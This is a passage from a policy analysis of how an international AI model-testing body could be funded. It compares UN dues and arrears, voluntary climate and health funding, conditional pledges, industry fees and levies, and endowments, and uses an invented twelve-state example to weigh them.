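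Because the limit depends on a state's own dues, a state can lose its vote while others that owe far more keep theirs. By January 2026, Venezuela had lost its vote with $38 million outstanding, while the United States could still vote despite owing nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*.

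The rule also lets a state stay in debt indefinitely. If a country with a yearly bill of 100 skips two years, it owes 200 and loses its vote. If it pays 101 the next year, when another 100 falls due, it ends the year owing 199 and can vote again. It can then keep its vote by paying 100 a year, without ever reducing the debt.

American payments have roughly followed this pattern. In September 2025 the United States owed about $3.88 billion, just short of the amount that would have lost it its vote in 2026, according to casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*. In August 2026 Eugene Chen, a former UN official, predicted that it would probably lose its vote in January 2027 unless it paid more. It removed that risk that September by paying $725 million, slightly less than one year's share of the regular budget.

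The threat of losing the vote therefore seems to keep debtors paying something, although it does not make them pay all they owe. This is partly guesswork, because the US government did not say that it paid to protect its vote. A US official said instead that payments depended on further reforms.

Brett Schaefer, who sat on the UN committee that works out the dues, told GZERO Media that losing its General Assembly vote would be mostly symbolic for the United States. It would keep its permanent seat on the Security Council, and Assembly votes are rarely close. Carlson and Tilemann, however, say the rule has so far prevented long defaults at the IAEA. It may be more effective there because a member that owes too much loses its vote throughout the agency, while at the UN it loses its vote only in the Assembly.

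Losing a vote over unpaid dues could matter in a testing body if members voted on which models to examine or when to publish. But the other members might be afraid to suspend the United States' vote, since the body would depend on American companies for many of the models it tested. Sanctions between rivals could also prevent a member from paying. In a 2025 UN debate, one delegate said that an American financial embargo had stopped his country from paying its dues. A testing body would need an exception for such cases, or one camp could take away the other's votes by having its banks block the payments.

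### Pressure for reform, or a way to buy control

The argument for withholding dues starts from the UN's rule that each state has one vote on the budget, which lets countries that pay almost nothing approve spending that others must fund. Schaefer says these countries have little "financial skin in the game". Refusing to pay may be the only way for a large contributor to make the majority listen. Grossi said he did not find the American position illogical, although he insisted that dues are an obligation. He added that the other top contributors privately agree with much of what Washington says, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*.

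The UN cut its 2026 budget by 9.2% and moved more than 2,000 jobs out of New York and Geneva to cheaper cities. The General Assembly adopted the smaller budget on 30 December 2025 without a vote, according to the research institute IISD. Washington's pressure may have worked, but the cuts do not by themselves prove that the UN accepted its criticism, because an organisation short of cash has to cut spending either way.

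Critics reply that paying is a legal duty that every member accepted when it joined. Withholding also cuts funding for both useful and wasteful work. By May 2026 the UN owed about $483 million to countries that had supplied equipment for peacekeeping. Many of these are developing countries, which were in effect lending money to cover the debts of much richer ones.

In April 2026 the United States told the UN that it would not pay unless the organisation cut costs and acted to counter China's influence. China objected that payments must not come with conditions, although it too has used money to shape the UN's work. Raphaël Viana David, who researches UN funding at the International Service for Human Rights, found cases in which China and Russia blocked or cut funding for investigations into human rights abuses.

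The most worrying example for AI testing is the International Energy Agency, which publishes influential forecasts of energy use. In February 2026 the United States, by then two years behind on its dues, threatened to leave unless the agency stopped modelling a path to net-zero emissions (Mathiesen and Munster, 2026, *US two years behind on payments to energy club*). The agency had already given more prominence to scenarios with higher fossil fuel use. The unpaid dues may have mattered less than the threat to leave, but together they show a large member pressing a technical body to change its analysis.

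Withholding dues is easier to defend when the complaint is about salaries, travel or the number of offices. A government that stopped paying because testers had found a dangerous ability in one of its companies' models would be attacking the body's purpose. In practice the two motives would be hard to tell apart, because the government could complain about waste a month after an unwelcome report and nobody outside could prove the connection.

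### The World Health Organization's attempt to rely on dues

The World Health Organization's (WHO) experience shows how hard it is to move from voluntary funding to dues. Dues, which WHO calls assessed contributions, made up less than 20% of its budget for several years, according to its *Assessed contributions*, and most of the rest was voluntary. In 2022 its members agreed to raise dues in stages to cover half of the core budget by 2030–2031. They approved a 20% increase in 2023 and another in 2025.

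The United States, whose share of WHO's assessed dues was 22%, announced in January 2025 that it would leave, and left a year later. The remaining members' dues come to 78% of the old total, and a 20% increase raises that to only about 94%. The increase was supposed to make WHO less dependent on a few donors, but it is too small to replace the dues of one member. WHO also lost the large voluntary contributions that the United States used to make.

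Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a candidate to lead WHO, wants members to pay more, according to The Jakarta Post. He says dues make up 20% or 30% of WHO's income and should make up more than 50%. However, dues can become a larger share of income without members paying more. If an organisation receives 20 in dues and 80 in gifts, and the gifts fall to 47, the share from dues rises from 20% to about 30%.

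When large countries are missing, the remaining members can cover the budget by paying much more. UNIDO's members account for only 62.5% of the UN scale of assessments, so their percentages have to rise by an average of 60% to cover its budget. An AI testing body using the same scale would need a smaller increase if only one of the United States or China refused to join. If both refused, it would have to raise everyone else's share by 72%.

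### A lower ceiling on any one member's share

Schaefer suggests spreading the UN's costs more widely, so that one missed payment does less harm. The simplest way would be to lower the 22% ceiling. This table shows how that would change the current scale if all other members shared the difference in proportion to what they pay now.

| Ceiling | United States | China | All others together | Increase for the others |
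|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (now) | 22% | 20% | 58% | None |
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 70% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 38% |

With a 10% ceiling on each member's share, the budget would lose 20% of its income if both rivals withheld their dues, compared with 42% now. But Japan's share would rise from 6.9% to about 9.5%, even though Japan already pays on time. Developing countries would resent a discount for the richest countries at the expense of poorer ones. The Group of 77 already complains that the largest debtor is also the only member to benefit from the present ceiling.

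A 15% ceiling on each member's share would also shrink the budget in the invented example of twelve states. When the members shared each dollar in proportion to how much they valued testing, all of them wanted a budget of $120 million. Under the ceiling, each of the ten smaller states would have to pay 7% of every dollar instead of about 4%. Another dollar is worth 5/G to a smaller state, where G is the budget in millions of dollars. That value falls to seven cents at about $71 million, so the smaller states would want a budget of that size. State A, which would pay only 15%, would like a budget of $267 million, but the ten smaller states could outvote it, leaving the body with 40% less money than it would have without the ceiling.

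If A and B then both withheld their dues, $50 million would be left, the same as without the ceiling. The lower ceiling would only reduce the drop from 58% of the budget to 30%. This would still help a laboratory, because it would not have hired staff and rented computers that it could no longer afford. The result depends on smaller states being unwilling to pay more than $5 million each, but a few rich countries outside the two camps might well pay more to keep the body independent.

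The largest members might also lose interest. A government that pays 10% of the budget has less reason to watch how the body spends it, and may expect the others to give it less say. For a testing body, losing these members' interest could be worse than losing their money. In a £66 million budget, American and Chinese dues would total about £28 million, which is less than half of what Britain spends on its own institute. A few committed countries could replace that sum, but they could not provide early access to American and Chinese models.

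## What keeps voluntary contributions coming

An international body can ask for voluntary contributions when dues fall short, and some bodies have relied on them from the start. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for 195 member governments, pays for its meetings from a trust fund of voluntary contributions. The fund's accounts go back to 1989 and list what each donor gave, so they are a good record of what governments do when they don't have to pay.

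In 2025 the fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs (CHF) and received 3.8 million, which reduced its cash from 17.8 million to 14.7 million, according to IPCC (2026). In June 2026 the panel's deputy secretary told a meeting in Bonn that only 19% of that year's budget had come in, the Pacific news service PINA reported. More than two thirds of the 2025 money arrived in the second half of the year, so the June figure looks worse than it is. But if governments keep giving 3.8 million a year and the panel carries out its planned work, it will run out of cash by the end of 2028, before it finishes its current round of reports.

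The panel could operate on 3.8 million a year if it held every meeting online from 2027 and stopped editing and translating its new reports. Its cash would then recover to 12.5 million by 2029. Most of the fund pays for people from poorer countries to attend meetings, so those countries would lose the most. Similar savings would be harder for a testing laboratory, which would spend most of its money on salaries and computing.

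The fund also depends heavily on the United States. IPCC (2025) puts American contributions since 1989 at CHF 53.4 million, about 30% of the total, and Chinese contributions at CHF 0.29 million. The Chinese figure excludes China's support for one of the panel's technical units, because that support does not pass through the fund.

### Dues and gifts at the UN climate secretariat

The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty behind the yearly climate summits, collects both dues and voluntary contributions. Its members approve a core budget every two years and split it according to a scale. The United States' share is 22% and China's is 20%, ThePrint reported, the same percentages as in the UN's own budget. For 2026, the United States owes about €8.5 million, China €7.9 million and the smallest members about €400 each. Germany adds €766,938 a year as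 the secretariat's host, according to UNFCCC.

Core payments to the UNFCCC fall due on 1 January, and members cannot choose what their money pays for. The secretariat also keeps a reserve of 8.3% of yearly core spending, or about one month's worth. By contrast, governments and private donors choose how much to give to its project fund and when, and they often restrict the money to one activity. UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026) reports that the secretariat can predict the timing and size of these contributions with little confidence.

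For 2024 and 2025 together, the UNFCCC secretariat had all of the €74.1 million it needed for its core budget, but only €130.2 million, or 60%, of the €215.6 million it had planned to spend on projects (UNFCCC, 2026). Dues therefore covered a much larger share of the core budget than voluntary contributions did of the project budget. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because members vote on the core budget, while the head of the secretariat approves the project budgets, which can include a good deal that no donor agreed to fund. When the secretariat cut its project plans to €137.6 million for 2026 and 2027, it had 54% of the money within six months.

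The core budget was also less secure than it looks from the final figure. In October 2024 the United States still owed €7.3 million for the year and China €5.6 million. The Hindu's *Severe budget crisis sparks concerns over future of UN-led climate dialogue* reported that the secretariat had by then shortened its opening hours, cancelled regional meetings and begun extending staff contracts by only a few months at a time. These cuts came from a shortage of both dues and voluntary contributions.

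The United States paid the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) €7.2 million for 2024 and €3.4 million in arrears, according to 284 Media's *Private Donors Step Up to Uphold U.S. Commitments to U.N* (2025). In January 2025, after President Trump moved to leave the Paris climate agreement, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg's foundation promised to cover the American share with other private funders. But nobody settled the American bill itself, and UNFCCC (2026) lists the United States as owing €6.96 million from earlier years and €8.46 million for 2026. Other members' dues, unspent money from earlier years and bank interest sustained the core budget through 2025.

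### Who has given money to the AI bodies

The UN AI panel also relies on donors. Its first report names four: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report does not disclose how much each donor gave, whether it gave cash or services, or what conditions it attached. They stress that this does not prove undue influence. They want donors to pay into a shared fund so that nobody can trace a particular finding to a particular government's money.

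The criticism is hard to answer because the panel could publish the four amounts and the conditions attached to each with almost no effort. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from the panel's opponents. A testing body would need even stricter rules because it would judge the products of named companies.

Neither the United States nor China is among the four donors. Germany and Japan are, and they are also among the largest government donors to the climate secretariat's project fund. An AI testing body that relied on gifts would probably compete with climate and health bodies for money from the same few governments.

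The UN has larger plans for a Global Fund for AI, which would help poorer countries obtain skills, data and computing power. In a July 2025 report, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed raising $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly from governments and foundations. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients would guide the fund, which would release money as recipients met agreed goals, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he noted was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. He did not mention any pledges in his published remarks, *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*.

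### Whether governments give when others give

Making contributions visible might encourage donors to follow each other. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr tested this in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). They put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token placed in a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the giver. The group gained 1.6 tokens in total, but a selfish student would have given nothing because each token given returned only 0.4 to the giver.

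Each student wrote down how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. A random draw then made one group member's list binding, so the answers had real consequences. Half of the students gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave, and 14% gave more as the others' contributions rose, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. Even those who followed the others tended to give slightly less than the group's average, which suggests that giving would decline if the game were repeated.

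Governments answer to parliaments and allies, so they may not behave like students contributing tokens in an experiment. The IPCC's accounts provide a rough test of whether governments give less when another government stops giving. The United States gave the panel CHF 2.0 million in 2016 and nothing in 2017. Other governments' contributions rose from about CHF 2.0 million to 3.9 million, and Britain, Norway and Sweden each gave more than four times as much as the year before. About CHF 0.8 million of the 2017 total arrived later, because the panel records a multi-year pledge in the year the donor announces it. Even without that money, the increase was more than 50%.

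The same thing did not happen in 2025. The United States had given nothing by the end of June. If it gave nothing later either, the other donors kept giving without replacing the US contribution: their total was about CHF 3.8 million, almost exactly what they had given in 2024.

Climate aid for developing countries has fared worse. Rich countries' pledges of public money for the next few years fell from about $40 billion to $11.7 billion in 2026, according to an analysis by the climate website Carbon Brief, cited in the Turkish report *ABD federal hükümeti COP31'e katılmıyor, finansmanda son 2 yılda %70 düşüş hesaplandı*. In the report, Ümit Şahin, a climate policy researcher in Istanbul, says that when America does not pay, other countries ask why they should give more. That fits the laboratory result, but European governments were also spending more on defence and might have cut their aid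 anyway.

A small donor can try to shame larger ones. *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response* (2026) describes how the Solomon Islands pledged $400,000 of its own money at the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya and called on rich countries to do the same. Even if this fails, publishing every gift is worthwhile because it costs little and lets outsiders check who is paying. But it also shows donors who has stopped giving, and the IPCC has published its donor list throughout its decline.

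### Pledges that count only if enough others pledge

A stronger method is the conditional pledge, in which each donor promises a sum but owes it only if total pledges reach a target. This removes the fear of paying while others hold back. It also gives each donor a reason to contribute, since the plan may fail without its share.

In the invented example, when the rivalry between states A and B is at k = 0.5, A pays the whole budget of $25 million and the other eleven members pay nothing. Raising the budget to $60 million would be worth ln(60/25), or about 0.875, times each member's weight, which is 25 for A, 10 for B and 5 for each smaller state. A would therefore be willing to pay up to $21.9 million on top of the $25 million it already pays.

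| Member | Pays now | Most it would accept paying | A possible pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 46.9 | 28.3 |
| B | 0 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| Ten smaller states together | 0 | 43.8 | 26.4 |
| Total, in millions of dollars | 25 | about 99 | 60 |

The members would together pay up to about $99 million for something that costs $60 million. The last column divides that cost in proportion to the most each would pay. A pays only $3.3 million more than before and gets a budget more than twice as large. B gains too, although it resents part of what A gets out of the tests.

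Donors respond more to how close a campaign is to its target than to a promise of refunds if it falls short, so fear of wasting their money is not the main reason targets affect them. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) studied a campaign in which a Florida university asked households to help buy computers. Promising to return the money if the campaign missed its target raised contributions by about 20%. Letters saying that the university already had 67% of the sum brought in almost six times as much as letters saying it had 10%. A testing body might therefore raise more if a few governments privately committed most of the money before it announced a target. The study involved small sums and private citizens, so the effect on states would probably differ in size.

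### How a conditional pledge can fail

The wide margin between $99 million and $60 million makes agreement possible, but it also encourages bluffing. A and any three of the smaller states could just about pay the $60 million by themselves, so B and the other seven could each claim to have no money and wait for someone else to cover their share. The target puts pressure on a member only if the others refuse both to replace its money and to lower the target. After months of negotiation, that member would not find either refusal very believable.

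Delay favours the members that lose least from it. Each year without an agreement, the twelve members miss about $39 million in net benefits, including $18.6 million for A and only $3.5 million for B. If holding out for a year got B's $5.3 million share waived, B would recover its loss in the first year of the agreement. A fixed deadline would help only if the organisers were prepared to let the round fail.

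A member that prefers failure is a different problem. At k = 1, B's weight is negative and A alone would fund a budget of only $10 million. For B, raising that to $60 million would be like losing about $18 million. The remaining members could still cover the cost, so B's refusal matters only if the rules require its signature. The target should therefore be a sum of money, with no list of countries that must take part. A would be tempted to insist on such a list, since few governments like to pay for something their rival gets free, but the list would in effect give B a veto.

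B could also do damage by promising $5.3 million and withdrawing after the total had reached the $60 million target. The sum would then drop below the target, and everyone else's promises could lapse. The organisers could prevent this by collecting the money in advance and holding it in a separate account until the total is complete, but governments with yearly budgets may find it difficult to pay early. An easier protection is to collect promises of perhaps $70 million before declaring the target met.

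### Matching gifts

A match similarly encourages donors to give, but without a fixed target. One donor promises to add a set amount for each dollar that others give. US law works this way for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, since it limits the US share to about a third of all contributions. Every two dollars from other donors allows the United States to give one more. If other donors cut their contributions, the maximum US contribution also falls.

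Karlan and List (2007) tested matching offers in letters to about 50,000 previous donors to an American charity. Offering a match raised income per letter by 19%. Matching each dollar with two or three dollars did no better than matching it with one. Donors seem to have taken the match as a sign that the cause was worth supporting, and to have cared less about the size of the match.

A government could use a matching offer mainly to save money. Suppose A announces that it will give only $1.50 for every dollar from another member. B would then pay $10 million and A would add $15 million, so the budget would stay at $25 million. No other rate would suit A better in this example. But B would have reason to doubt that A would give nothing if B refused, since A would rather pay $25 million alone than see the laboratory close. A matching offer from a donor outside the group, such as a foundation,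 is more likely to bring in new money, because the foundation has no existing contribution to withdraw.

### Pledging for several years at once

The IPCC has asked its members for multi-year pledges, which would let it plan beyond the next budget. A few governments have made such pledges before. In 2018, France promised CHF 4.66 million, which it paid in four equal installments from 2019 to 2022. Denmark promised CHF 1.54 million that year and paid the last of it in 2022. These payments continued through the pandemic and helped the panel when the United States was giving little.

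Multi-year pledges kept France and Denmark paying for a while, but did not turn them into permanent donors at the same level. France's new gifts were CHF 0.57 million in 2023 and CHF 0.61 million in 2024, about half its former yearly payment. Denmark had made no new gift by mid-2025.

In a replenishment, many donors pledge together, which makes it easier for each to see that the others are paying. But the pledges also expire together. Most of the climate aid commitments that collapsed in 2026 had run out in 2025, just as the United States withdrew and several European governments were cutting their spending. Germany, France and Japan had not announced new plans by the November summit, so some of the missing money may still come.

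An AI testing body could lower this risk by asking for three-year pledges and having a third of its donors renew each year. Donors would feel less pressure to give than when they all pledge together, but a single bad year would threaten only a third of the body's income. Donors may refuse to commit for three years unless the body can change its tests as AI models change.

### Letting donors choose what they pay for

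Many donors give more readily if they can earmark the money. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States together gave the IPCC about CHF 0.9 million in the 2025 budget, earmarked for a technical unit in Malaysia. The donors could support a developing country's part in the work, and the panel got money it might not otherwise have received.

Earmarking can leave less popular projects short of money, as it has in the climate secretariat's project fund. By June 2026 one project, which covers training, regional cooperation and carbon markets, had €29.2 million against a two-year budget of €17.9 million, according to UNFCCC (2026). Three others had nothing. The rest of the fund, excluding the popular project, had about 38% of what it needed, compared with 54% for the fund as a whole. Some of the surplus is meant for 2028 and later, so the imbalance is a little smaller than it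 looks.

The technical review of countries' climate reports is the part of this work most like AI testing, because experts check what governments say about themselves. It had 37% of its budget in June 2026, and had received 31% in the previous two years. Such checks are necessary, but donors get little thanks for funding them, least of all from the country under review. A testing body could easily end up with plenty of money for conferences and training courses but too little for running tests.

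Earmarking would do more harm in a body that spans two blocs. If the United States paid only for tests of Chinese models and China only for tests of American ones, each test might be sound, but the rivalry would determine which tests were run. A body could instead let donors name a type of risk, such as biological weapons, while its own scientists chose the models. It could also set aside a fixed share of every earmarked gift, perhaps a fifth, for work that nobody wants to sponsor. The climate secretariat already adds a charge of about 13% to most spending, though this pays for administration.

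### Keeping some benefits for those who pay

Germany pays the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) more reliably than almost any other government. Besides its ordinary dues and its contribution to the core budget as host, it finances a separate fund for the meetings in Bonn, budgeted at €5.2 million for 2024 and 2025. UNFCCC notes that this money always arrives in full near the start of the year. Germany has a general interest in climate policy, but Bonn also gets the jobs, the hotel bookings and the standing of a UN city. This is only one case, and Germany also pays its other dues promptly, but it supports the idea that governments pay more dependably when they get something others do not.

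In the invented example, a smaller state pays about $2.6 million under the $60 million agreement. If it left and the others stayed, the cut to the budget would reduce its benefits by only about $0.2 million. To keep it, the body would need to offer other benefits, worth roughly $2.4 million a year, that the state would lose by leaving. Training places for its own testers, time on the shared computers or an earlier date for a test it had requested might be enough.

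Warnings about dangerous models should not be reserved for members that pay. A country that does not learn of a flaw may leave it open for criminals to exploit, and the damage could spread to members that paid. Withholding warnings would also hurt the poorest countries most, because they are the most likely to miss a payment. Reserving services such as training and computing is safer, but it does little to attract countries such as the United States or China, which can buy them at home.

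### When a foundation pays for a missing state

Private money can arrive quickly when a government leaves. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *UN Special Envoy Michael R. Bloomberg Announces Effort* says that the foundation also covered missing American payments to the climate secretariat during Trump's first term. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) shows that the foundation gave $12.05 million of the $37.0 million the project fund received in the first eight months of 2026, more than any government. The foundation, the medical charity Wellcome and two smaller climate funders together supplied about half of the total. China gave $0.3 million, and the United States is not listed.

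The secretariat used €6.9 million from a non-government donor in place of dues, spending it on work it had planned to pay for from the core budget. It recorded the spending in the project fund and kept the American debt on the books. UNFCCC cites the high level of unpaid dues and the expected withdrawal of a member, presumably the United States, as the reasons. It does not name the donor. Bloomberg is the most likely, because no other private donor gave that much in the first half of 2026, but the money could have come in earlier.

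This arrangement avoids the worst effect of a private rescue, which is to release a government from its obligation, but other members are still tempted to pay less. In the invented example, an unconditional $10 million from a foundation would lead A to cut its own payment from $25 million to $15 million, leaving the laboratory no better off. The foundation could avoid this by offering the $10 million only as part of a conditional pledge, on top of what A already pays.

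Simon Stiell, who heads the climate secretariat, thanked Bloomberg but said that government funding "remains essential". Governments contribute more than money. A minister who has to find the dues each year has a reason to ask what the laboratory has discovered, and a government, unlike a foundation, can change its country's law when a test goes badly.

Donors' independence is also a greater concern in AI than in climate work, because many of the people rich enough to replace a state's contribution made their money in technology and may own shares in the companies being tested. Chinese officials might see an American foundation as a stand-in for the American government, and American officials might see a Chinese foundation the same way. A testing body could refuse money from AI companies and their large shareholders, limit each private donor to perhaps a tenth of the budget, and publish every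 funding agreement. These rules would make its findings more credible but would also turn away some of the donors most willing to pay.

A body also cannot assume that foundations will cover a shortfall. The IPCC recorded about CHF 98,000 from foundations between 1989 and mid-2025, less than Norway alone gave in the first half of 2025.

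## Fees, levies, endowments and reserves

An international body funded by dues and donations depends on governments to pay. Some bodies have reduced this dependence by charging fees for a service, collecting levies from companies, spending investment income or building reserves for years when income falls. An AI testing body could try any of these, but charging companies would make it dependent on the firms whose models it tests.

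### Fees for a service that companies want

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, lets an inventor seek a patent in many countries with one application. It runs similar systems for trademarks and designs, and applicants pay a fee each time. WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts income of 945 million Swiss francs (CHF) over the two years, 96% of it from fees. Patent applications bring in 76%. Member states contribute CHF 35.2 million, so WIPO would lose less than 4% of its income if every government stopped paying.

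The fees also come from both camps. WIPO's *Annex 1* estimates that applicants filed 275,900 international patent applications in 2025, including 73,718 from China and 52,617 from the United States. Neither government could easily cut off this money, because doing so would make it harder for its own companies to protect their inventions abroad. The main risk to WIPO's income is a fall in demand from businesses. WIPO expects 3% less from fees in 2026 and 2027 than it budgeted for the previous two years.

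Fees protected WIPO's income but did not keep politics out of its budget. In 2007 the United States and its allies blocked two budgets over allegations against WIPO's head, Kamil Idris, according to a leaked American cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. WIPO could keep operating because its founding treaty lets spending continue at the last approved level.

A longer dispute concerns the Lisbon system, which protects product names linked to a place of origin. The United States does not belong to it and objects to covering its losses with patent and trademark fees. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2015), the United States accepted the 2015 budget on the understanding that those fees would not support Lisbon. In 2017 it refused to approve the next budget until members met its demands. Deere Birkbeck (2017), in *WIPO's Program And Budget Stand-Off Highlights That Member States Must Act*, put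 the Lisbon deficit at about CHF 1.5 million, compared with WIPO's two-year budget of over CHF 700 million. She warned that giving in would let one country "cherry pick" WIPO's activities because its companies pay a large part of the fees.

Members settled that dispute within days, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2017), but the argument has continued. The United States refused to join the consensus on the 2026–2027 budget, objecting to the money for Lisbon and to repeated references to the UN's development goals. The budget passed anyway, according to the American patent office's *Report on the 2025 WIPO Assemblies* (USPTO, 2025). Squires (2026), who heads that office, called for WIPO to put more of its patent income back into the patent system in *Remarks by John A. Squires before the 2026 WIPO Member State Assemblies*.

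China and the United States have also fought over who runs WIPO. Before the 2020 election of its director general, China accused the United States of warning smaller countries not to vote for the Chinese candidate (Zheng, *China says US is trying to block its candidate*). A secure income may make the post more attractive, since whoever wins it has money to spend.

Charging for AI tests would be harder. Patent applicants pay because they want what WIPO offers, but a developer has little reason to buy a test that might delay its product unless it gets something in return, such as mutual recognition of the results. A body with the British institute's £66 million budget that examined 30 models a year would have to charge an average of £2.2 million per model. Large developers could easily afford that, unlike universities and small companies.

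The body would also have very few customers. If one developer made six of the 30 models, it would supply a fifth of the income, as much as China would under the UN's scale of dues. The developer could threaten to take its models to a cheaper or more lenient laboratory, and the testers would know this when they wrote their report.

### How the oil levy works

A levy removes that choice because the law requires every company in a certain business to pay. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), based in London, use one to compensate victims of oil spills from tankers. Their main fund has 123 member states. Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude oil and heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute.

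Each state reports who received oil and how much. The member states then decide how much money the fund needs, and the fund divides this by the total tonnage and bills each company directly. In November 2025 members set a levy of £8 million for general costs. Spread over about 1.45 billion tonnes, this came to roughly half a penny per tonne (IOPC Funds, 2025). Levies for three earlier spills brought the total to £34.5 million, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. A company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the years used for these calculations would owe about £236,000.

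Companies have paid 98% of the contributions due on the oil reports that the IOPC Funds received, according to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026), while the UN expected to collect 91.1% of this year's dues. Reporting is the weak point, because the IOPC Funds need governments to identify the companies. At the end of 2025, 30 members had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic was 26 years behind.

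The fund can respond by billing companies using its own estimates, based on data from sources it trusts. It can also postpone compensation to a state's public authorities if the state's reports or its companies' payments are at least two years late. Postponement applies to 16 members, including Russia, where two tankers spilled oil in 2024. Private victims such as fishermen can still collect compensation. An AI testing body could similarly withhold training or computing time from a government that did not enforce the levy.

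Sanctions can block levies as well as dues. Western sanctions have stopped Iran from paying its contributions to an international oil spill fund, according to Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*. The fund has waived interest on the unpaid contributions since 2023 and still covers spills in Iran. A testing body that collected from Chinese companies would need a similar rule, and preferably bank accounts in more than one country.

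### A levy on AI investment

A very small levy could pay for a substantial testing body. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $740 billion in 2026. A 0.01% levy on that investment would raise about $74 million a year, with about $22 million from Amazon, $20.5 million from Alphabet, $17 million from Microsoft and $14.5 million from Meta.

Investment is a convenient measure because listed companies publish it, but it is a poor guide to who creates the risk. Some of it pays for things other than AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced models, rent much of their computing power and would pay only indirectly. Income would also halve if investment halved. The oil fund avoids such a drop by setting the total first and adjusting the rate to match.

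The bigger weakness is that all four companies are under American jurisdiction. Congress would have to pass a law requiring them to pay, and a later Congress could repeal it. The body would then lose all its income, whereas if it were funded by dues on the UN's scale, an American refusal to pay would take away 22% of its income.

The oil fund doesn't face this danger because its payers are spread across many countries. The United States is only an observer, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong. Companies in India received 17% of the oil that counted towards contributions in 2024, and those in Japan and South Korea about 10% each. Advanced computing is far more concentrated. The UN panel estimates that about 75% of top AI supercomputer capacity is in the United States and 15% is in China.

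Congress would be unlikely to tax American developers for a shared laboratory unless China imposed a matching levy on its own. If countries split the $74 million in proportion to their supercomputer capacity, American companies would pay about $55.5 million, Chinese companies $11.1 million and companies elsewhere $7.4 million. To check these amounts, the body would need to know how much computing power each company had. Oil deliveries are hard to hide and not very sensitive. A full count of Chinese AI chips, however, would show Washington how well its export controls were working, so Beijing would probably refuse to provide one.

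A fixed Chinese contribution might avoid this problem. The oil treaty lets a state take over its companies' payments, and China could likewise pay an agreed sum without revealing who owned which chips. Its contribution would then be much like ordinary dues, with the same risk of late payment.

Governments could instead collect the levy where people use AI. The oil fund charges the company that receives the oil, wherever the tanker was loaded, so importing countries can enforce the levy themselves. Similarly, the EU, India and Japan could charge AI companies a small percentage of their sales to local customers. No single government could then stop all the money. The United States would probably see this as a tax on American companies and might retaliate, and the companies could pass the cost on to their customers. But this is the only version of the levy that could start without American or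 Chinese consent.

### Whether a tester can be independent of the companies that pay

The obvious objection to fees and levies is that testers may go easy on the companies that pay them. This happened in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment, compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did.

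For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people recheck some readings. They later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. This supports the case for a compulsory pooled levy, since a company that cannot choose its tester or negotiate the price has much less leverage over the tester. But the experiment changed several things at once, so pooling the money may not have worked without the random assignment and the rechecks. An AI body should adopt both of those safeguards too, for example by having a second team repeat a tenth of its tests.

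An industry that pays a pooled levy keeps some influence over the body it funds. American drug companies pay compulsory fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over terms such as review times. The companies can together press for faster reviews, although no single company can punish the agency for an unfavourable decision. AI companies would have the same opportunity whenever a levy came up for renewal.

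Deere Birkbeck describes a similar concern at WIPO, where industry groups may believe that their fees entitle them to a decisive say in its other work. Companies seem to have less control over the oil fund, because they pay for it but governments decide what to charge and which claims to accept. But the fund is a weak guide to AI testing, because it compensates victims and does not inspect the companies that finance it.

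Chinese officials would have reason to distrust a testing body funded entirely by four American companies, even if it set its levy for ten years at a time and kept company representatives off its board. The body would be more credible if Chinese developers also paid the levy, even a small share of it.

### Living on investments

An endowment is money that a body invests permanently, spending only part of the returns. The Crop Trust, an international organisation in Bonn, uses one to support genebanks, which store seeds and other plant material to preserve useful varieties for farmers and plant breeders. Genebanks and testing laboratories need steady funding because a short interruption can destroy a seed collection or break up a team of specialists.

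The Crop Trust began in October 2004. By the end of 2025 donors had given $297 million to its endowment, about 96% of it from governments, according to its *2025 Financial Statements*. Investment had raised the fund's value to $398 million, according to its *Finance and Investment*. The trust may spend up to 4% a year of the fund's average value over the previous three years, which is not yet enough to cover its spending. In 2025 it withdrew 3.31%, or about $10 million, which covered just under half.

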